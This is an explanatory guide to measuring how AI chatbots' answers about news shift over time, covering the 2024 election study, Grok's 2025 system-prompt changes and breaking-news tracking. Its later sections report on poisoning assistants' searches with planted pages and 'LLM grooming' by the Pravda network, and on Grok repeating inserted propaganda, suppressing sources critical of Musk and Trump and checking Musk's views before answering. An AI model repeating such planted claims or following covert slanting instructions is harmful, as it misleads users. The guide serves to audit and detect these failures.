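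Kaplan also found that readings from the same unmodified model differed by up to about three points between rented servers. A tracker that tests an open-weight model on its own equipment should therefore run both versions on the same server.

The reasoning setting made a much larger difference. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on data in which 75% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers about self-interest were only 1.2 points worse than those of a copy trained on correct advice, which is within ordinary variation. With reasoning off, they were 30 points worse. The experiment used deliberately harmful training, not a provider's update, and its questions were not about news. Even so, a tracker that tests an update only with reasoning on could miss a change that affects people who use a faster mode, so it should compare the two versions in each mode the app offers.

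## Separating changes in the model, the search results and the world

An assistant's answers can change even when its provider has not announced a new version. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked how several chatbots scored presidential actions in the weeks before the November 2026 midterms. Every model's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, so run-to-run variation was probably not the only cause. The paper suggests that providers may have sent questions to different models or updated a model, or that the chatbots may have found new information on the web. A single series of scores is not enough to tell which of these happened.

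An assistant's answers can change because the assistant changed (its model, system prompt or filters), because it received different search results, or because of new events in the world. A tracker can narrow down the cause by comparing questions that only some of these changes can affect.

### The 2024 election study

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) designed the questions in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* with this problem in mind. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, they put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models, most of them every day. They wrote 573 questions by hand and asked each on its own and with each of 21 added phrases, such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". They also took 32 questions from existing tests.

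| Type | Name in the study | Number | Example | What could change the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control questions about the election | Endogenous | 158 | When is the 2024 US presidential election? | The assistant |
| Event questions | Exogenous | 415 | Which candidate do voters think will handle the economy best? | The assistant, search results and the campaign |
| Unrelated questions | Baseline | 32 | A school maths problem | The assistant, but not its election safeguards |

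If only the event questions change, the first causes to check are the campaign and the search results. If the control questions change too, the assistant has probably changed. The baseline questions then help distinguish a general update from one that affects only answers about elections, such as a stricter safeguard. Cen and colleagues asked the baseline questions once a week, so those answers could date a change only to within a week.

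Although there were 158 control questions, 113 of them were on one subject, the models' own policies and habits, such as whether a particular model usually gives short answers. The other 45 were about the election process, the candidates' pasts and political issues before 2024.

Eight of the 12 models had no web access: three versions of Claude, four GPT models and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Perplexity's model had search built in. The other three were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro with a Google search tool, which let the researchers compare each model with and without search. These versions only approximated the consumer apps. The researchers ruled out the apps because they limit the number of questions and because earlier chats could influence later answers.

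The study cost the researchers $33,482, and OpenAI and Google contributed another $11,300 in credits. Tracking only change over time could cost far less, because Cen and colleagues used only the plain version of each question for that part of their analysis, less than 5% of what they asked.

### Measuring change by the distance between texts

Many of the election questions have no single correct answer, so Cen and colleagues measured how much the answers changed instead of grading them. A small language model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then compared embeddings by their cosine distance:

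distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| × |**v**|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Two identical lists have a distance of zero. The study's embeddings had 384 numbers each.

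For each question, the researchers calculated the distance between each day's answer and the average of all answers to that question during the study. They averaged these distances within each category and plotted the averages by date. A lasting jump in the line, which they call a step, suggests that something changed that day.

The measure has two weaknesses for a news tracker. It does not capture accuracy, because "eleven people died" and "nine people died" have very similar embeddings, while two differently worded refusals may be further apart. It can also miss a large change in the middle of a study. If a model gives one answer for the first 50 days and a different one for the next 50, the average lies halfway between them, so both answers are equally far from it and the line stays flat. Comparing each day's answers with those from the first week avoids this.

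### Three steps in the record

GPT-4o's answers shifted abruptly on 2 October 2024. The researchers had requested the model by an alias, and on 2 or 3 October OpenAI moved that alias from the May version to the August version. No other model's answers jumped on that date, so the update is a convincing explanation. However, the paper is inconsistent about where the shift appeared, first describing it among the models without search and later saying that it appeared only when GPT-4o had search.

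The step on 3 September is harder to explain. It appears in several Claude and GPT models without web access, mainly on questions about predictions and exit polls, and hardly at all on questions about the election process. Before that date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically replied to a question about vote shares that "it's not possible to accurately predict" them. Afterwards its reply opened with "I apologize, but I cannot predict future election results". The meaning was almost the same, but small changes like this one persisted across many questions.

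Cen and colleagues found no known update that would account for the step. Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed several models on the same day, and the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was pinned. A change in the researchers' own software would explain the timing better. Their Perplexity series switched to a new model name on about the same date, so they may have edited the software then. The paper does not discuss this possibility, and a dated log of every change to the software would help settle it. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no step, but its answers varied so much that a small one could have gone unnoticed.

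A third step, on 24 September, also has no clear cause. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet without search, it appeared in answers to the event questions but not the control questions. One day, the model wrote that its forecast for Kamala Harris "still reflects a net unfavorable rating", and the next day it referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". News cannot have caused this change directly, because the model had no access to news.

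The answers also varied irregularly between the steps, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero for the models without search. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's chances, one day it mentioned an investigation into his son, and another day it mentioned classified documents and his age. Cen and colleagues considered the source of this variation unexplained, but the rounding and server effects described earlier are a likely cause.

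### Biden's withdrawal and the shortened answers

The original questions covered Biden and Donald Trump. Biden left the race on 21 July, and two days later the researchers added questions about Harris. They kept the Biden questions so that those series would continue uninterrupted. A news tracker can do the same when an event makes its questions outdated, as long as it reports the new questions as a separate series with its own starting date.

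The researchers also compared how strongly the models associated 27 descriptions, such as "trustworthy", with each candidate before and after Harris became the nominee on 5 August. Biden's share fell for almost every description. Cen and colleagues warn that this does not show the nomination caused the fall. The second period lasted 99 days and included all three steps. The comparison also combined models with and without search, although only those with search could have retrieved news of the nomination. Reporting the two groups separately would give better evidence of the nomination's effect.

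The limit on answer length also distorted the results for models with search. To save money, the researchers cut every answer off after 128 tokens, and models with search often began by summarising the question and reached the limit before answering it. These fragments resembled each other whatever the model would have written next, which probably explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search showed none of the steps that appeared without it. In GPT-4o with search, incomplete answers became more common around 11 October, which may itself have created a step. A tracker that limits answer length should therefore record which answers reach the limit and watch whether their share changes.

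All the models in the study date from before July 2024, so its findings are weak evidence about today's assistants. Its lasting contribution is its method of asking control, event and baseline questions in parallel, with and without search. The researchers also published their questions and the answers.

Fixed questions can also reveal changes over longer periods. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four models in September 2025 how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university, and repeated the test a year later. Only one model was still available under the same name. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about a fifth smaller. The startup pitch had stayed the same, so the change probably came from how the provider ran the model. Facchini calls this "version drift" and distinguishes it from "product drift",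 in which the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind a name.

### A difference-in-differences calculation

If a tracker grades the answers, it can also use control questions to estimate roughly how much of a change came from the assistant. Suppose it asks 100 event questions and 100 control questions in June and again in July, and updates the answer key as the facts change.

| | June | July | Change |
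|---|---|---|---|
| Event questions | 88% | 80% | −8 points |
| Control questions | 94% | 92% | −2 points |
| Difference | | | −6 points |

This subtraction, also used in the earlier comparison with a pinned model, is called difference-in-differences. Based on the control questions, a change in the assistant appears to have lowered scores by 2 points. The remaining 6 points could come from the search results, from events or from a change in the assistant that affects only answers about news.

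Part of the remainder could also be due to chance. If both sets of questions have the within-question variance of 0.03 from the earlier example, and the tracker collects five answers to each question, each change has a standard error of 1.1 points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 9 points. With only one answer per question, the interval would include zero.

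The method assumes that if the search results and events had stayed the same, the score on the event questions would have changed by as many percentage points as the score on the control questions. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. As with the linked question sets, percentage points can be misleading near the top of the scale. On the log-odds scale used for those sets, the controls' fall from 94% to 92% is equivalent to a fall from 88% to about 84% on the event questions. That leaves about 4 points unexplained instead of 6, and a tracker should report both figures.

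A change in the model can also affect the two sets differently, as it apparently did in Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 September. The calculation would have attributed that whole shift to search results and events, although the model had no search. The assumption that a model change affects both sets equally is safer when the controls resemble the event questions. For a question about the death toll of yesterday's ferry accident, a good control is one about an accident ten years ago, in the same wording and with search on. The tracker can also check whether both sets moved by similar amounts after known model updates.

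### Runs with search off

Asking the event questions again with search off tests the model more directly. The scores will be much lower, as they were in the BBC-based test, but the useful comparison is between rounds. If the search-off score falls as much as the ordinary score, the assistant itself has probably changed. If it stays the same, the cause is more likely to involve search or events.

Runs with search turned off cannot reveal every change in the model. An update may make the model write worse search queries or misread the pages it finds, and neither fault will appear when it does not search. Questions about very recent events are also of little use in these runs because the old and new models will both fail to answer them, so it is best to include some questions about events from before both models' knowledge cutoffs.

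### Replaying stored documents

Document replay tests how a model uses documents. A tracker saves the pages that an assistant found in June and gives them to July's model with search off. If June's model is still available, the tracker can test each model with each month's documents. The invented scores below account for the eight-point fall in the previous example.

| | June's documents | July's documents |
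|---|---|---|
| June's model | 88% | 83% |
| July's model | 86% | 80% |

Changing the model lowers the score by 2 points with June's documents and by 3 with July's. Changing the documents lowers it by 5 or 6 points, depending on the model, so the documents account for most of the fall. For this comparison, the grader must use the answer key that was current when the tracker saved the documents. Otherwise, it will mark correct answers from June's pages as wrong.

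The effect of the documents still includes both changes in the search results and changes in events, so someone has to read the saved pages behind the new errors. If a reliable page with the right answer was already online and the assistant did not find it, the search failed, which is the likely cause in the ferry example. If no reliable page had the answer yet, the cause was the reporting available at the time. If the saved pages contained the answer, the model misread or ignored them.

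In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) show how much a search index can matter when the model stays the same. They asked a DeepSeek model 400 general-knowledge questions, supplying documents from a stored collection of web pages, then repeated the test after making the searchable part of the collection seven times larger. They kept the prompt the same and always gave the model the top eight documents. For each index, they stored the documents and asked every question twice with exactly the same text.

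Answers from the small and large indexes disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but two answers based on identical documents also disagreed 10.9% of the time. Subtracting this variation leaves about 10 percentage points of disagreement attributable to the larger index. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because new correct answers offset many of the new mistakes. On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small index and another both times with the large index.

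The effect was smaller on a second set of 200 questions, where only five answers switched in this consistent way. Neither set was about news, and the researchers enlarged an old collection instead of adding new pages. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the method than for how much a news index will change answers. A tracker that replays documents should likewise ask each question at least twice.

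Ning and Li controlled the whole system, whereas someone tracking ChatGPT or Gemini can only approximate it. The assistant may read many pages it does not cite, and outsiders usually cannot see which passages it received, in what order or with what instructions. It may also search again after reading the first results, which a fixed set of documents does not allow. The cited pages are also a biased sample, because the model chose them, and they vary a lot between identical requests.

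The tracker can test how well replay approximates the live product by replaying documents on the day it collects them. Suppose two live answers to the same question agree 90% of the time. If replayed answers agree with live ones 88% of the time, replay is probably close enough to be useful. If the replayed and live answers agree only 70% of the time, the replay is missing something important, and a change in the replayed answers is weak evidence about the product.

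### The changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

The methods above are easier to judge when tested on changes whose dates and causes are known. In 2025, xAI attributed several sudden changes in Grok, its assistant on the social network X, to changes in the assistant's instructions.

Researchers could have easily detected one of these changes by asking unrelated questions. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered Grok's system prompt, and Grok began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it did so even when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of HBO's streaming service. Neither the news nor better search results could plausibly explain those answers. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*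 (2025) reports that xAI said whoever made the change had bypassed its review process.

An earlier change to Grok's instructions could have looked like a problem with search. In February, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had not asked for approval. The company removed the line. A tracker would probably have seen certain sources disappear from answers about misinformation while its control questions stayed the same. Difference-in-differences would have suggested a change in search or events. Giving the model the missing pages through the endpoint, without the altered prompt, could have shown that it still used them normally, which would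 have suggested that the app's instructions were the cause.

In July, several changes to Grok came so close together that a weekly tracker could not have separated them. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions telling Grok to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to PolitiFact. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update reactivated some old instructions. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and changed the instructions again on 11 and 15 July.

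A tracker that asked once a day at a fixed time would have had a two-in-three chance of catching the 16-hour fault, compared with about one in ten for a tracker that asked once a week. A tracker using the endpoint might have missed the fault however often it asked, because the faulty instructions applied to Grok on X.

xAI found the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones matter. It identified three lines, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Outsiders can run similar experiments when a company publishes its system prompts, which xAI promised to do after the May incident.

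The New York Times did this with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put the questions to Grok through its API, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but named the left when given the one from 6 July. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

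FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) presents the Times's results, which show that by 11 July the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left. The answers that moved left were mostly about social issues such as abortion, so a single average would have hidden much of the change. The test is good evidence that the instructions affected Grok's political answers, but it cannot reproduce everything that users saw on X. Published prompts may also be incomplete. Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July incident did not appear in the prompt history it published.

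Instructions, search and events can also affect each other. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", according to xAI. The meme had spread after a faulty update to an earlier model, and Grok 4 repeated it. Grok 4 also looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI responded to both problems by changing the system prompt. Correcting an answer based on a bad search result therefore does not always require changing the search index.

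### From pattern to likely cause

The table lists the patterns a tracker is most likely to see. The first step in every case is to check that the change exceeds ordinary variation. Several causes can act at once, so after finding one, the next check may reveal another.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Control and event questions both change in one assistant | A new model, system prompt or filter | Repeat both sets with search off; read the provider's release notes |
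| Only event questions change, in one assistant | Search results, or a model change that affects news | Run the event questions with search off, then replay stored documents |
| Only event questions change, in every assistant | Events, news coverage or an outdated answer key | Check the key against the saved sources |
| Control questions change in several companies' models on the same day | The tracker's own software or grader | Read the software's change log; regrade stored answers |
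| Unrelated answers mention the same subject | A faulty system prompt | Ask more baseline questions in the app and through the endpoint |
| Certain sources disappear, but control questions stay the same | The search index, or an instruction about sources | Replay the missing pages; read any published system prompt |
| Many answers change, but the average does not | Gains and losses that cancel out | Compare results by topic and with same-day repeats |
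| Answers become unusually similar or incomplete | A length limit | Count the answers that reach the limit; read a sample |

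## Tracking answers in the first hours of an event

In the first hours of an event, an assistant can answer most questions about it only by searching the web, where there may be few reliable reports and many copies of the same rumour. Suzgun and colleagues point out that it then has to judge sources of uncertain quality and reconcile conflicting accounts. Sometimes an assistant doesn't search, and it may then deny that a real event happened because its training data ended before the event.

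Chatbots once avoided some of these mistakes by declining to answer, but NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) observes that they declined less often as they adopted live web search. A tracker therefore needs to start within hours of an event, because the assistants may have corrected their answers by the next day.

### Data voids

A data void is a search term for which little or no reliable information exists. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how people exploit these gaps. Its simplest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. So few pages mention it that someone could easily get a new website onto the first page of search results. According to *Making Sense of Data Voids* (Data & Society, 2024), Google calls the same problem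 an "information gap" to avoid a name coined by a Microsoft employee.

Breaking news can turn an obscure name into a popular search within minutes. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit then tried to link the town and the gunman to Antifa, the left-wing movement, knowing search engines had little else to show. They got the claim onto the first page of results and into the suggested searches.

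Within hours, Newsweek ran a headline saying that far-right media were blaming Antifa for the murders. Search pages cut off the end of the headline, which named the source of the claim, so readers there saw only the accusation. Golebiewski and boyd conclude that even headlines meant to refute a rumour can spread it. A tracker that publishes results during an event should therefore put the confirmed fact in its headline instead of the rumour.

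A void can also cover one detail of a well-reported event. On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Every major newspaper soon reported the capture, but no official picture of Maduro in custody was available at first. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes the fakes that circulated in the meantime. An assistant could have confirmed the capture from many reliable pages that morning without finding any reliable information about the photographs.

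### The denials of Maduro's capture

Some assistants denied even that the capture had happened. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern that day, Wired magazine asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free default versions of the first three, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it, adding that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, the AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

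Wired said the wrong answers were expected because the training data for the ChatGPT model it used ended in September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the centre asked it the same question on 5 January. The model had almost certainly not been retrained in two days, so the training cutoff alone could not explain the earlier denial.

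According to the Tow Center, assistants do not search for every question, because searching costs money and slows the answer. An automated router determines when to search, using signals from the question and its context, and companies do not disclose how it works. The router may wrongly treat the training data as sufficient. Perplexity gave Wired a different reason, saying its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

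There is good evidence that ChatGPT made its error because it did not search, but one correct answer two days later does not show that the routing was inconsistent. OpenAI could have adjusted the routing after Wired's report, or the router could have responded to the growing coverage. The problem may not have been over by 5 January, when Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked ChatGPT whether Trump had captured Maduro and the answer treated the reports as speculative. Republic World's question was worded differently from Wired's, which may also have affected the answer. Repeating Wired's question twenty times on the morning of 3 January would have shown how often ChatGPT searched and how often it was right when it did.

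A tracker can check for this fault by asking each question twice, once with the app's default settings and once with search forced on, if the app allows it. If only the default answer is wrong, the assistant probably failed to search. The tracker should also save the first page of results from an ordinary search engine in every round. If that page has the right answer and the assistant does not, a data void probably did not cause the error.

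### Full Fact's questions before and after each fact check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested whether publishing a fact check changes AI models' answers. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. The models were ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini, all accessed through developer endpoints.

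The results it published in August list 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. One entry can cover several models' mistakes about the same claim. Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos, many of them from breaking stories such as the war with Iran. The table gives examples of what happened next.

| Claim | Wrong before the fact check | After the fact check |
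|---|---|---|
| A fake picture of a broken Ryanair window is real | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three corrected |
| An AI-generated picture of Earth came from the Artemis II mission | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Grok corrected; both Gemini models still wrong |
| A video of a march in September 2025 shows one in May 2026 | ChatGPT and all three Gemini models | Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrong |
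| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant is real | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok still wrong |

When asked whether Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, Grok correctly said no but wrongly claimed that Mamdani had accused the country of having "lost its moral compass". After the fact check appeared, Grok dropped that claim but made a new error, saying that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. A tracker that checked only for the original error would have counted this as a success.

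Several corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is fairly direct evidence that the articles helped. This fits the Stanford test described earlier, in which models rated claims much more accurately when given summaries of fact checks. But other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway. To estimate how often that happens, Full Fact could ask each question several times before publishing its article. Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

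OpenAI objected that the endpoint does not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. The second objection matters for much of the list, because a model that cannot open a post has to guess what the picture shows. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, so the result does not show what the website would have answered before the fact checks existed.

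### Foreign propaganda in chatbots and search engines

Chatbots did much better in a test by NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, as NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported in August.

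The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, assess the premise or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of this counted as muddled. For instance, Meta AI presented a fabricated magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

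When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only complete failures. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this generous standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots. The AI summaries above the search results failed most often, though Google's debunked most of the stories and Bing's did not.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. The first objection limits how much the test shows about ordinary use, but it applies equally to the chatbots and the search engines, so it does little to weaken the comparison between them.

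These results do not contradict Full Fact's, because the two tests were run at different points after the stories broke. Some of NPR's stories were up to seven months old when the chatbots received the questions, and NewsGuard had already written fact checks of all 15. Full Fact asked its first question before publishing its own fact check. The claims it tested also relied heavily on images, and two of its three Gemini models were from an older generation. NPR's test is good evidence that chatbots can reject propaganda once reliable reports exist, but it provides little evidence about how they answer in the first few hours. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper that found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

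Microsoft stopped showing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with it, and Google said that some of its answers had since been updated. If a tracker sends its questions to a company during an event, it can no longer tell whether later answers improved because of better reporting or because somebody fixed the answers to those particular questions. It is better to share the questions after the rounds are over, unless an answer could put someone in danger, such as by giving a false evacuation route. The tracker should report such an answer at once and record the time.

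### Falsehoods planted for assistants to find

Some people publish false pages so that assistants will repeat them. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how easy this can be by publishing an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He told Scientific American that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*).

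Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the falsehoods in neutral, excited and sceptical wordings. The assistants used, cited or listed the planted page in 31% of the 504 answers. Pages with very low visibility on the web never appeared. When an assistant used or cited a planted page, it gave no warning 73% of the time.

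False claims about recent events were the easiest type to get into an answer. One such claim was that all small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. But the researchers chose quiet events, such as conferences and exhibitions, and measured the answers 25 days after publishing the pages. A shooting or an earthquake attracts far more reporting, which may push a planted page out of the search results, although the first reports may also be wrong. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about the first hours of a major event.

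The wording of the question made no reliable difference to how often planted pages appeared, but assistants warned about the content in 41% of the relevant answers to sceptical questions and only 16% of those to neutral ones. A tracker that uses only sceptical questions will therefore make assistants look more careful than they are with most users.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and that put out 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) adds that the American Sunlight Project, a group that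 studies disinformation, had warned a month earlier that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at people. The group called this "LLM grooming".

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok through the web apps, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. In a separate count, 34 answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites. Nearly all of the 34 came from Copilot, and only four used the links to support a false claim.

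All 34 came from questions about obscure details that closely matched Pravda stories, and none from questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers concluded that the assistants cited Pravda because they found little else, which suggests data voids rather than successful grooming. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

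Much of the gap between a third and 5% probably comes from the choice of questions, along with the different chatbots and grading rules. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter Pravda's claims. The small study covers 13 questions on one day, so it cannot rule out grooming in general. The network can still do harm through data voids, because it publishes millions of articles and can fill a great many voids. Euronews (2025) reports a later NewsGuard test in which six chatbots repeated a fabricated story about the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu as fact, several of them linking to Pravda sites.

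Some developers take the risk to training data seriously. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of a new language model removed the network's sites from its training data. But this part of the dispute hardly matters in the first hours of an event, because a model cannot have learned in training about a rumour that began this morning. A planted page can reach the answer only through search.

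### A protocol for breaking news

The people running a tracker should decide in advance what kinds of events will trigger it. A reasonable rule is to start when an official body or two independent news organisations report an event of a listed type, such as an attack, a disaster with deaths or the removal of a national leader. A viral screenshot of a wrong answer should never be the trigger, because tracking only after a known failure will make assistants look worse than they are. The people running the tracker should also log events that met the rule but that they didn't have the staff to cover.

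Question templates save time. The table fills them in for the invented market hall explosion of 12 October, where a rumour blames a bomb.

| Purpose | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant accept that the event happened? | Did [event] happen in [place] on [date]? | Was there an explosion at the market hall on 12 October? |
| A fact with a stable answer | What caused [event]? | What caused the explosion at the market hall? |
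| A fact that changes | How many people has [authority] said...? | How many people have the police said died? |
| Rumour, neutral wording | Did [rumour] happen? | Did a bomb cause the explosion? |
| Rumour, assumed true | Who did [rumour], or why? | Who planted the bomb in the market hall? |
| Control | The same question about an old event | What caused the explosion at the town's mill in 2014? |

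A question that assumes the real event happened, as Wired's did, is worth adding because assistants may deny a true premise as well as accept a false one. The rumour questions should use the words people are using. Guerra and colleagues found that adding phrases from a planted page to the question made the page somewhat more likely to appear. If a second rumour starts at noon, the tracker can add questions about it then, with their own start time, and leave the existing questions unchanged.

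Two rumours, each asked in both wordings, and one question of each other kind make eight questions. Asking each five times gives 40 answers per assistant in each round, which is about what the apps allow. Guerra and colleagues had to slow down to 40 questions an hour when ChatGPT limited their two free accounts. Each question goes into a new chat because a follow-up can change the answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer.

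The tracker can run a round every hour for the first 24 hours and then once a day until day 14. That makes 37 rounds, or 7,400 answers from five assistants. Human graders can manage the daily rounds. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. The hourly rounds need an AI grader, as well as journalists to keep the answer key current so that each answer is graded against what was known at the time.

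If the answer key changes in the last six hours of the first day, hourly rounds continue for another day. If an assistant is still repeating a false claim on day 14, daily rounds continue until day 30. A correct answer is never a reason to stop early, because the error may return or a new one may appear in the next round. On day 30, the tracker asks every rumour question many more times as a final check.

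### How long corrections take

Two measures describe how quickly the answers improve. The time to first correct answer runs from when a reliable source establishes a fact until the assistant first gives it. The time until a false claim disappears runs from the first reliable rebuttal until the start of three consecutive rounds in which no answer repeats the claim. Both measures start when reliable information is published rather than when the event occurs, so that the assistant isn't penalized for officials' delays.

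In the market hall example, the fire service and police announce at 10:20 that a gas leak caused the explosion and that there was no bomb. One assistant then gives the following answers, with five repeats of each question.

| Round | Gives the correct cause | Repeats the bomb claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Cause not yet established | 3 of 5 |
| 11:00 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 12:00 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
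| 13:00 | App unavailable | App unavailable |
| 14:00 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 15:00 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 16:00 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 17:00 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 18:00 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 19:00 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The first correct answer came in the 12:00 round, and the last round without one was at 11:00, so the tracker should report a range of 40 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes after the announcement rather than a single time.

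One correct answer in five is little help to most users, so it makes sense to also report when at least four in five were correct. The 14:00 round was the first to reach that level. Because the 13:00 round is missing, the change could have come at any time between 12:00 and 14:00, so the range is two hours wide, from 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 40 minutes. Filling the gap with a guess would make the result look more precise than it is. Missing rounds may also be more common when a story is busiest and the apps are under heavy load.

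The bomb claim was absent at 15:00 but returned an hour later. By the definition above, it disappeared between 16:00 and 17:00, which was 5 hours 40 minutes to 6 hours 40 minutes after the rebuttal. Stopping at the first round without the claim would have given a time two hours shorter. Asking only once a day, at 10:00, would have shown only that the claim was gone from the answers by the next morning.

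Even these ranges describe only the answers the tracker collected, and other users may have received different ones. If the assistant had a 20% chance of giving the correct cause at 11:00, all five attempts would still have failed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Similarly, an assistant that still repeats the false claim in one answer out of ten will give 15 answers in a row without it about 21% of the time, so the final check needs to be larger. With 60 answers to a question, an assistant that repeats the claim 5% of the time would avoid it in every answer in only about 5% of checks.

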